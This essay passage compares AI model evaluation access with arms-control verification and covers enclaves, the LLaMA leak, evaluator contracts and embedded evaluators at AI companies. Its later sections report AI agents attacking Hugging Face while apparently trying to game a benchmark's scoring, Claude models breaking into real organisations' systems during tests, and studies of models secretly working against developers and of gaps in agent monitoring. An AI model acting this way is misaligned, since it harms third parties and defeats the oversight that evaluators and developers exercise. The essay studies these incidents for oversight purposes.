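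Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version of a model an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about the model's design. This would help honest developers avoid confusion, but a dishonest one could give two models the same identifier. A fingerprint calculated from the weights would be harder to fake.

The public service would then have to run in enclaves too, so that outsiders could see which fingerprint it was using. Microsoft already sells something similar. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an Azure service that runs a language model in an Intel TDX enclave, with a publicly verifiable policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions.

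The standing instructions matter because the same weights can behave differently with different instructions or safety filters. Fingerprints can also differ for harmless reasons. For example, a company might store each weight in fewer bits to save money, which would change the fingerprint completely but the model's behaviour only slightly. Evaluators would then have to decide whether the change was large enough to require another test.

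An easier check would be to send some disposable questions to both models and compare the log-probabilities. This should catch a crude substitution, but not a developer who changed the public model the following week.

### Fixed tests and open-ended research

A fixed test suits this procedure well because both sides know in advance which program will run and what kind of result will come out. Exploratory research suits it less well, because each new step may need another approval. If every experiment needed as much human time as the 2024 pilot, 40 experiments would take:

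40 × 26 minutes 52 seconds ≈ 18 hours

The machines would need less than 50 minutes. The 18-hour figure is probably optimistic, since the pilot used a tiny test and a public model, and the staff were all available at once.

This matters less when the next step needs only new prompts rather than new code. Prompts are data, so the two sides could approve a program that answers any prompt the evaluator sends, up to an agreed number. The evaluator could then read an answer, think of a better attack and try it at once, without the developer seeing the answer or the attack. AVERI used a prepared set of prompts, but the basic design doesn't rule out this kind of testing.

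New code is harder, though Pour Demain's design helps by providing a set of adjustable tools. A researcher who needs a new kind of probe, or wants to fine-tune the model with an unusual loss, still has to go back to the developer. More flexible tools would reduce these delays but would also give an attacker more ways to combine them.

Tests of hacking ability are also difficult because the model may need tools and a network of practice targets, all of which would have to fit inside the protected system. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make such tests safer, because if the model tampered with its test environment, the enclave's fingerprint would stop matching and the machine would halt. But the attestation they describe measures software as it loads, so catching later changes would need additional monitoring.

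Government evaluators may help settle some of these questions. CAISI, the American institute, has a research agreement with OpenMined to develop private evaluation methods using PySyft, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The March announcement says the work will inform voluntary standards but names no model, developer or deadline. It gives effects on workers and productivity as examples of what to measure. In those evaluations, the confidential material might be a company's records rather than questions about weapons.

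Developers will also want some protection from evaluators they can't watch. If Google can't read the prompts, it can't tell whether an evaluator is testing the model's safeguards or collecting answers to train a competing model. A limit on the number of prompts would help, because an evaluator can learn a lot from 30,000 answers, while the distillation campaigns Anthropic described involved millions.

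## How arms inspectors verify secret objects

Evaluators who test a model inside an enclave want to learn about an object they aren't allowed to see. Arms inspectors have the same problem with nuclear warheads and chemical plants.

Suppose a country agrees to dismantle 100 warheads. It could deliver 100 sealed containers of scrap metal and keep the warheads. Opening the containers would expose the fraud, but if the warheads were inside, the inspector might learn how to build one. Allowing that would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids countries with nuclear weapons from helping others to get them. Similarly, chemical inspectors need to know that a factory isn't making nerve agents, while the factory's owner wants to protect the recipe for a profitable drug.

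### Managed access

Under managed access, the host lets inspectors into a sensitive site but negotiates what they can see and do there. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* details the rules for challenge inspections, which a country can request when it suspects another of breaking the treaty. The inspectors can't be nationals of either country.

At the drug factory, the host could remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. It could also limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. The laboratory could then report that it found no trace of a nerve agent without identifying the drug's ingredients.

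The host can also limit how many buildings the inspectors enter, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. Suppose a site has 20 buildings, three of them hide illegal work, and the inspectors may enter five. The chance that they miss all three is:

15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 ≈ 40%

They have a 60% chance of entering at least one of the three, although they see only a quarter of the site.

A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to address the suspicion of a violation in another way. It could lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It can take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep material that proves irrelevant.

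The main weakness is the delay before inspectors get access. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country, and then has up to 108 hours to let them in. Inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site, but they can't search people or private cars. This matters less for chemical tanks, which are hard to move, than it would for a model, which someone could delete or carry out on a drive.

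The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can get into sites faster. Its annual inspections of Iraq's declared sites missed a large secret weapons programme that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. In 1997, the agency's members adopted a Model Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

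The protocol (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) normally requires inspectors to give 24 hours' notice. If they are already visiting a site, they can ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice. A country can request managed access to protect trade secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon. But inspectors must still be able to do what is necessary to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

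Under the IAEA's older standard agreement, inspectors can treat a commercially sensitive manufacturing step as a closed box and measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves. If 100 kilograms of uranium go in and 97 come out, they know to ask about the other three, even if they never see the machinery.

### An inspection that went badly

Norway and the United Kingdom have tested managed access in exercises between two invented countries. In December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site that stood in for a warhead storage facility. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors learned little.

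The hosts gave the inspectors no building plans and described the facility so ambiguously that they misunderstood its purpose. They couldn't work out how someone might secretly remove material. The hosts also refused to discuss how the warhead containers were built, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals would work. Fire and explosives rules restricted the inspectors' plans and their time in the building.

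The organisers had told the hosts to put security first and to help only when asked, so the exercise was probably harder than an inspection with a cooperative host. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that inspectors and hosts need to agree on procedures well in advance, because a cautious host making decisions on the day is likely to restrict too much. They also suggested asking why each piece of information is secret. For example, a host might safely reveal some details of a building's security if it changed the arrangements to compensate.

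### A light that shows only pass or fail

Inspectors need an instrument to find out what is in a container, even when they are standing next to it. An information barrier is a device that measures the secret object and shows only an agreed result, such as a green light for pass or a red light for fail.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) distinguishes between attribute tests and template tests. An attribute test looks for an agreed property, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A host that knows the minimum knows how much plutonium it can remove and still pass. A template test compares the object with a measurement of a reference warhead. This makes cheating harder, but the inspectors need a reference they trust.

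Both sides also have to trust the device. The host needs to know that it won't reveal anything secret, and the inspector needs to know that the green light reflects a genuine measurement. If one side builds the device alone, the other may suspect a hidden function. The host will probably keep the device before the inspection and could tamper with it then.

Norway and the United Kingdom tried to solve this problem by jointly designing a device that measures gamma radiation to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. They began with radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium so that they could discuss the work freely, according to the UK Government's *UK arms control verification programme*. They used ordinary commercial electronics and wrote the software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in code much closer to the processor's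 instructions, to see which was easier to check.

In 2012 they tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and then improved its accuracy. In 2015 they still called it a research tool and said that using it in real inspections would be challenging.

Inspectors can also guard against rigged equipment by choosing at random which copy to use. In the 2010 exercise, the two sides agreed that the host would supply and operate the equipment, subject to random selection and a confirmatory inspection, according to slides from the UK Government (2012). Suppose the host supplies ten copies of a device, and the inspector picks one to use and takes the other nine apart. If the host rigged one copy, the inspector would have a 10% chance of using it and a 90% chance of taking it apart. But the method works only if the inspector can recognise a rigged device, which may be difficult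 if the change is inside a chip.

### One cell of a zero-knowledge detector

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without recording the secret measurement. Their method applies the idea of a zero-knowledge proof to a physical object instead of a calculation.

The design sends a beam of neutrons through the warhead to a grid of detector cells. Some parts of the warhead block more neutrons than others, so the counts would normally form an image of its interior. To hide the image, the host secretly adds counts to each cell beforehand. This preload is the image's negative, with more counts where the warhead lets fewer neutrons through. The preload and the measurement should then add up to the same total in every cell, which was 5,000 in Glaser's (2015) simulations.

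Suppose a genuine warhead adds 1,800 counts to one cell. The host preloads 3,200:

3,200 + 1,800 = 5,000

If the host has removed some of the plutonium, more neutrons might get through and add 2,100 counts:

3,200 + 2,100 = 5,300

Neutron counts vary randomly, so the inspector has to decide whether a difference of 300 could be chance. The standard deviation, a measure of the usual variation, is the square root of the expected count:

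√5,000 ≈ 71

300 ÷ 71 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations

A genuine warhead would produce a difference this large in only about one cell in 45,000.

If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees about 5,000 counts in every cell, the same as with nothing in the beam. The inspector could have predicted this result before the inspection, so it reveals nothing about the warhead's design.

The random variation also has to be the same in every cell. If the host preloaded exactly 3,200 counts every time, only the warhead's 1,800 would vary, with a standard deviation of about 42. After enough measurements, an inspector could calculate the 1,800 from that deviation. The host therefore preloads each cell by exposing it to neutrons, so that the preload varies randomly too. The total then has a standard deviation of about 71, whatever the warhead contributes.

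### Stopping the host from changing the preload

A dishonest host could match the preload to the altered warhead:

2,900 + 2,100 = 5,000

To prevent this, the inspector tests a trusted reference warhead as well, and chooses at random which preloaded detectors to use with which warhead. If the host prepared 3,200 for the reference and 2,900 for the altered warhead, the inspector would swap them half the time. The totals would then be 4,700 and 5,300. The host's chance of avoiding a swap five times is:

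(1/2)⁵ ≈ 3%

The host could instead preload both detectors with 3,050 counts. The reference would then give 4,850 and the altered warhead 5,150, each about two standard deviations from 5,000. One measurement might not be conclusive, but over four measurements the altered warhead's total would be 600 counts too high. The standard deviation of that total would be 141, so the difference would again be about 4.2 standard deviations.

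### Tests with metal cubes

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of warheads. They used seven detectors, each a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, so the detectors have no electronics for anyone to tamper with.

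The expected total was about 1,200 bubbles per detector. The last column of the table shows how often a genuine item would differ from the expected result by at least as much as the tested item did.

| Item tested | Chance of a difference this large from a genuine item |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube added | Less than one in a trillion |
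| One steel cube removed | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The last fake would pass if the two sides agreed to reject only results that a genuine item would produce less than 1% of the time. It would fail at a 5% limit, but so would one genuine item in 20. Repeating the test would help distinguish the fake from genuine items.

Philippe and colleagues also calculated how well a host could cheat when an inspector tests several items. Suppose there are ten items, including the reference, and an item with the wrong preload has a 10% chance of passing. The host's best strategy is to make the other nine all fake, which gives it at most this chance of success in one round:

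1/10 + 9/10 × 1/10 = 19%

They suggest that even this might be low enough to deter cheating, and further rounds would reduce it.

The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it is good evidence for the principle but doesn't show that the method would work on warheads. A later test used a different method, which can distinguish between isotopes such as plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 (*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, 2017). Researchers are still working on related problems, including how countries could use cryptography to exchange data about their warheads (*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, 2025).

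No treaty appears to have used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge detector to confirm that an object is a warhead. In 2012, Glaser and colleagues explained that US-Russian agreements limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors could count by looking at missile silos, submarines and bombers. Warheads in storage would need a new method. Glaser later told Princeton Alumni Weekly that negotiators had not yet taken up warhead verification, partly because it might expose classified information.

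### The trusted reference

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, held a tabletop exercise on the zero-knowledge design in September 2014. Its researchers liked the inspector's last-minute random choice, which could also work with other kinds of detector. But Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the test shows only that the items match, so if the reference were an empty container, every other empty container would pass.

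Inspectors could take the reference warhead from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to rely on fakes to defend itself. They would then have to make sure nobody swapped it between inspections, because the design requires the warhead itself to be present each time. Norway and the United Kingdom call the general difficulty the initialization problem. Inspectors need to know that an object is what the host claims when it first enters the system, but the most secret objects are the hardest to check.

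The design also protects the secret only when everything works. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the cell in the example would hold only its preload of 3,200. The inspector could subtract that from 5,000 and learn that the warhead adds 1,800. Marleau and colleagues warn that small errors in positioning the warhead could also reveal its edges, perhaps gradually over many inspections. The risk of exposure may deter a host from cheating, but faulty equipment could expose an honest host's secrets too.

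Information would also leak if inspectors could tell old bubbles from new ones, because they could then count the new bubbles and ignore the preload. Glaser raised this possibility in Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*. Philippe and colleagues assume that inspectors see only the total.

### When a yes or no is enough for a model

A pass-or-fail answer works for the fingerprint check on whether customers get the model that evaluators tested, because the tested model serves as the reference. But evaluators still need to know that the company gave them the real model to test, which is the initialization problem.

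A device could also report whether a model scored above an agreed limit on a secret test of dangerous knowledge. This would have the same weakness as an attribute test. If the limit were 50%, a model that scored 49% would pass, and a developer who knew the limit could aim just below it.

A pass-or-fail answer doesn't suit most research on models. Inspectors can treat a difference between two warheads of the same type as suspicious because the two should match, but a new model should differ from the old one, and nobody has a model known to be safe to use as a reference. A researcher looking for a hidden objective also doesn't know in advance what to ask, and a failing result wouldn't explain what the model had done.

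Letting researchers choose new yes-or-no questions would help, but it would weaken secrecy. An inspector who could keep changing the threshold for the plutonium ratio could halve the possible range with each answer, so ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth (1/1,024) of its original size. Similarly, seven answers would reveal the exact number of layers in a model known to have between 1 and 128. A terabyte of weights contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it this way would take about 8 trillion answers without compression. Like egress limits, yes-or-no answers therefore protect the weights much better than they protect trade secrets.

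Managed access is easier to apply to AI models because it doesn't depend on a fixed question or a reference. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in couldn't query the main model involved. Under a rule like the one for challenge inspections, OpenAI could have withheld the model, but it would have had to make every reasonable effort to let the researchers test their explanations another way, perhaps by running their prompts and showing them the answers. Chemical weapons inspectors can insist on this because governments have accepted the duty in a treaty, but outside researchers usually depend on what the developer has agreed to.

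## Agreements, vetting, on-site access and legal duties

In February 2023, Meta offered researchers a copy of LLaMA, its new language model, if they accepted a licence agreement. It considered applications case by case from academics, industrial laboratories, government and civil society organisations (Meta, 2023). About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent lets people download files from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down.

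### How one copy became thousands

The developer shawwn told The Verge how he got his copy. While he was downloading the torrent, he found that whoever made it had accidentally included the personal download link Meta had sent them. The link still worked, at 220 megabytes per second. LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the whole set would take:

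118 billion weights × 2 bytes = 236 GB

236 GB ÷ 220 MB per second ≈ 18 minutes

He shared the link, and Meta switched it off within two hours. About 90 minutes later, he had put all the files on a cloud service that didn't charge for downloads, and he assumed that thousands of people used it. This is one participant's account, and he was partly guessing about how Meta's approval system worked.

On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta asked GitHub to remove shawwn's download script. GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories, the original and its copies, according to its copy of Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). That made LLaMA less convenient to find, but it didn't affect the torrent or the copies of the model people already had.

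In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta that it "should have known" the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering access through an API or a restricted environment on its own machines instead of handing over the files. But they accepted that having the full model allows research that is harder to do on a closed system.

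Meta's only known technical control was the personal link. Meta could use it to identify a careless recipient and could disable it, but the link did not protect a file after the download.

### What the licence could do

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed only non-commercial research. Recipients couldn't transfer or sublicense their rights, or use LLaMA for military purposes or surveillance. Any breach ended the licence automatically, and the recipient had to cover Meta's losses and legal costs from any resulting claims. Disputes would go to courts in San Mateo County, California.

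These terms could deter people with a career or a university's reputation to lose, especially if they knew Meta could trace a leak. They also settled in advance who would be liable. But few researchers could afford to compensate Meta for the loss of an expensive model, and the licence did not bind strangers who downloaded the torrent, since they had never agreed to it. Meta relied on copyright against those strangers. Whether copyright covers model weights is unsettled, because they are calculated by a training process rather than written by a person.

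The licence also set no rules for storing the files and didn't require recipients to report a leak or delete their copies when it ended. It let them distribute LLaMA for their own non-commercial research, as long as they included the licence. That might cover giving a copy to a colleague, though it would be hard to justify a public torrent on those grounds.

Better drafting would have fixed these gaps, but it wouldn't have recovered the files. Meta soon stopped trying to restrict access this tightly. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, which almost anyone could download after accepting a licence.

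### Downloads for verified researchers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes bringing back restricted downloads for some models. Most models would stay open, but if one was too dangerous to publish and had clear scientific benefits, the developer could let only "credentialed researchers" download it. Recipients would have to meet security standards, like users of UK Biobank or dbGaP, an American database of genetic and health information.

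The security standards are the main improvement on LLaMA, because Meta also approved its recipients individually. The number of recipients matters too. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of leaking the file, independently of the others. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10%

With 500 recipients, it is:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

The 0.5% figure is an assumption, but a large enough group will probably leak a file eventually, even if its members are very careful. A research programme that lets in 500 laboratories would be much more useful than one that lets in 20, so the developer would have to weigh usefulness against the risk of a leak.

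UK Biobank is also an awkward precedent for this proposal. It has since stopped sending out its data files, and by mid-2026 hundreds of institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. Its experience better supports the other arrangement that Özcan and colleagues suggest, in which researchers use a model in a protected environment without getting the weights.

Özcan and colleagues hope that better ways of tracing copies could make wider release safer. For example, a developer could mark each recipient's copy with tiny changes to the weights, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its source. This would identify the leaker only after the model was public, but recipients might be more careful if they knew about the mark. Someone who wanted to hide the source could fine-tune the model or round its weights to disturb the mark, and Özcan and colleagues accept that people may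 get around current techniques.

### The terms of an evaluator's agreement

Most evaluators of closed models never receive the weights, so their agreements mainly cover logins, documents and what they may say afterwards. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually negotiate a separate contract for each evaluation and that the public rarely sees the terms. The table lists the main subjects such a contract would need to cover.

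| Term | What the two sides decide | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, tests and staff the evaluator can use | An early result raises a question outside the scope |
| Confidentiality | What the evaluator must keep secret, and from whom | The definition is so broad that it covers the findings |
| Expiry | When accounts and other access end | A forgotten login still works |
| Data destruction | What the evaluator deletes, and when | Nobody can check for other copies |
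| Breach notice | How quickly each side reports a leak or stolen login | The victim doesn't notice |
| Disclosure | Who hears about a dangerous flaw, and how soon | The developer delays a fix, or attackers hear first |
| Publication | Who can read, change or block the report | The developer removes an embarrassing finding |

Some of these terms work better when software enforces them. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, which is safer than relying on an employee to close them on time. They also suggest giving evaluators only the information their role requires and logging which files they open. Hurel and colleagues, who rated each kind of access by its security risks, recommend similar limits. They want agreements to specify whether the developer, the evaluator or both are responsible for each protection.

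Data destruction is harder to enforce and can conflict with good research. If an evaluator deletes every transcript, nobody can check the report when the developer disputes it. The developer could instead keep an encrypted archive that neither side can open alone. This would preserve the evidence without leaving a readable copy on the evaluator's laptop.

Developers and evaluators should notify each other of breaches. An evaluator who loses a laptop has to warn the developer, which can then cancel logins and check for misuse. The developer should warn the evaluator if secret test questions end up in its training data.

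Confidentiality clauses protect a company's legal rights as well as its image. Under American trade-secret law, a company must take reasonable steps to keep information secret or risk losing legal protection for it. A developer that showed its training methods to visitors without a confidentiality agreement might therefore weaken its case against someone who later stole them. This is a good reason to have a confidentiality clause, but not to extend it to everything the evaluator learns.

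### Vetting for secrecy and for independence

Developers vet evaluators to learn whether they will keep secrets, and background checks help with this. The checks are little help in judging whether an evaluator is too close to the developer, a concern for readers of the evaluator's report.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but specialist evaluators are scarce, and those limited to one company at a time may also become more dependent on it.

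Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial relationships, and that people wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. They also want standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for the most lenient auditor.

### Prior review by the developer

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made a similar promise, and a few days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published.

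The developers had a legitimate concern that a report might describe a training method that competitors could copy or a weakness in a safeguard that attackers could use. A new evaluator may not realise which details are sensitive. Reviewing a report before publication also lets a developer correct factual errors. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluation firms while those firms learned how its models worked. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish.

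The information a company most wants to protect may also be evidence of a risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model hides its mistakes because of how the company rewards it in training. If the company removes the description of the rewards as a trade secret, readers can't judge the explanation. Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Depending on how the contract defines "confidential", the company could use that clause to block almost any finding.

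OpenAI said it doesn't ask to approve the full text of reports. It normally removes confidential information and lets evaluators say whether there were major redactions.

METR's practice suggests a workable compromise, in which an outside reviewer reads the passages a company withholds from the public. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, it read an unredacted copy and commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

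In a separate pilot with several companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR sent participants a draft a week before publication. It told them the draft was for notice rather than approval, but made small corrections in response to their comments.

Even with these terms, METR admits that it needed good relationships with the companies, challenged redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and sometimes held back unflattering claims. It also offered participants a "silent exit", which apparently let a company leave the pilot without METR announcing it. Even if a contract prevents a developer from vetoing a report, the developer therefore keeps some influence, because the evaluator will probably want access again in the future.

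### Safe harbour for researchers without a contract

Many researchers have no agreement with a developer beyond the terms every customer accepts. If they test a model's safeguards, the developer may suspend their accounts for breaking those terms, or may threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments by AI companies to protect such research.

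A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour protects those researchers from losing their accounts. Under it, the company could let universities or other trusted organisations approve researchers, and it would offer a fair appeal to anyone it suspended.

One objection to protecting researchers is that criminals would pose as them, as fraudsters already do to collect data for distillation. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection would depend on what a person did, so someone who sold a stolen login or attacked a hospital couldn't claim it. Protecting accounts from being blocked is riskier, because a company may have to decide whether to block someone before it knows what they are doing. University approval would help, but a researcher with no institution would struggle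 to get it.

Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established practices, and only if the protection doesn't create a "liability gap". If a careless test damaged a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital should still be able to claim compensation from someone.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a fairly strong safe harbour. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators who study their models after release. The evaluators must avoid certain harms, such as deliberately disrupting the service or misusing people's data, and must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. The company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. The promise covers only evaluators the company has accepted, so it is narrower than the safe harbour Longpre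 and colleagues propose.

### Clean rooms and clean teams

Companies often need to show secrets to people they don't fully trust. In a proposed merger, for instance, each company may want to study the other's prices and customers, but they would still be competitors if the merger fell through. They therefore appoint a clean team of people who don't set prices or sell to customers. The team reads the confidential files and gives everyone else only agreed summaries.

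Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company show its most sensitive information to only some of the auditors, on site and under an especially strict confidentiality agreement. At an AI evaluator, for example, two people might read the full description of how a model was trained and then tell their colleagues which dangers to test for. The colleagues would know what to look for without learning how to train a competing model, but they would have to trust the two readers' judgement.

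A clean room is a controlled space where people read the files. Visitors can't bring phones or remove documents, and an escort may stay with them throughout. Companies use similar rooms for reviews of source code. Charnock and colleagues list clean rooms, escorts and personnel screening among the physical protections AI developers could copy from other industries.

These precautions can't stop visitors from remembering what they read, and they can interfere with an investigation. According to Reuters, the companies discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work. A colleague's presence will probably discourage staff from telling an evaluator that managers ignored a safety problem. METR has asked for private interviews with staff.

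### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an early but short and restricted test of on-site access at OpenAI. METR, which worked with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published its findings on 26 August.

The visit produced useful information despite the restrictions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the agents as trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR concluded more specifically that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scoring worked, and less at stealing the answers. Outsiders could hardly have told this from the damage at Hugging Face, because the distinction depended on records inside OpenAI.

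METR has since proposed a fuller procedure for investigating incidents. According to Tom's Guide, investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Studying training conditions would often require access to trade secrets, so evaluators may need much deeper access to explain an incident than to describe it.

### Employee-level access at Anthropic

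In September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Anthropic is paying for this work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators said anyone embedded at an AI company should have no other major commercial ties to it. The joint business group makes Accenture a poor choice by that standard, even if its staff are competent.

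METR, an outside evaluator, takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

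Anthropic has divided its outside evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require some redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

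At the third tier, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what was removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees can talk to the METR team much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

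Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Excluding the architecture makes sense for security, because a few design details could be valuable to a competitor and easy to remember. But it probably also limits white-box research, because anyone who can read a model's activations layer by layer can count the layers and see how many activations each contains.

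According to Infobae, Anthropic also set out four conditions for good evaluators: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio doesn't yet have the freedom to publish. That may be reasonable for a new relationship, but a report that the company had to approve deserves less weight.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The daily access is similar, but a bank can't remove examiners whose findings it dislikes, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

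By early November, METR had reviewed two sections of the August risk report, according to METR's *Updates*. It is too soon to tell whether employee-level access helps reviewers find serious problems that shorter evaluations miss. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's earlier risk reports without that access, so comparing the old and new reviews could eventually provide some evidence.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

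OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against the company, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.
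- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

Goodfire's work is notable because in January Charnock and colleagues had found no public case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model. But thezvi thinks it looks more like contract work than an independent assessment, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

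Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the clearest on publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system had been off for a month, Apollo could ask for the logs and publish what they show. Without logs, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. The rule guards against publishing gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of testimony that may be the only evidence of a problem. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

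These are serious evaluations, but the evaluators have less than the employee-level access that Altman promised. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to thezvi, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and an analysis of internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed work is narrower.

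The agreements came after a dispute over contact with evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators will learn less from interviews.

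Outsiders have found problems at OpenAI with much less access than Altman promised. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI monitors its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. A narrow project can therefore be worthwhile if its question is well chosen, but it can't show whether the company left a worse problem out of scope.

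### When a test reaches the real world

Outside evaluation carries risks besides leaks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test environments were supposed to be sealed off, but a setup error let the models reach the internet. METR is investigating, according to Tom's Guide.

Anthropic then paused external cyber evaluations, as it explained in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause was a sensible precaution if the company couldn't be sure that other tests were sealed, but it also stopped outsiders from measuring the abilities that had just caused the damage.

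An evaluator's agreement should therefore cover harm to third parties as well as leaks. It could state who checks that a test environment is sealed, who can stop a test and who compensates victims. It could also set a date for reviewing any suspension of testing and let the evaluator announce it. Otherwise, a developer could keep extending a reasonable safety pause, and readers of its next risk report might not know that outside testing had stopped.

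### Duties under European law

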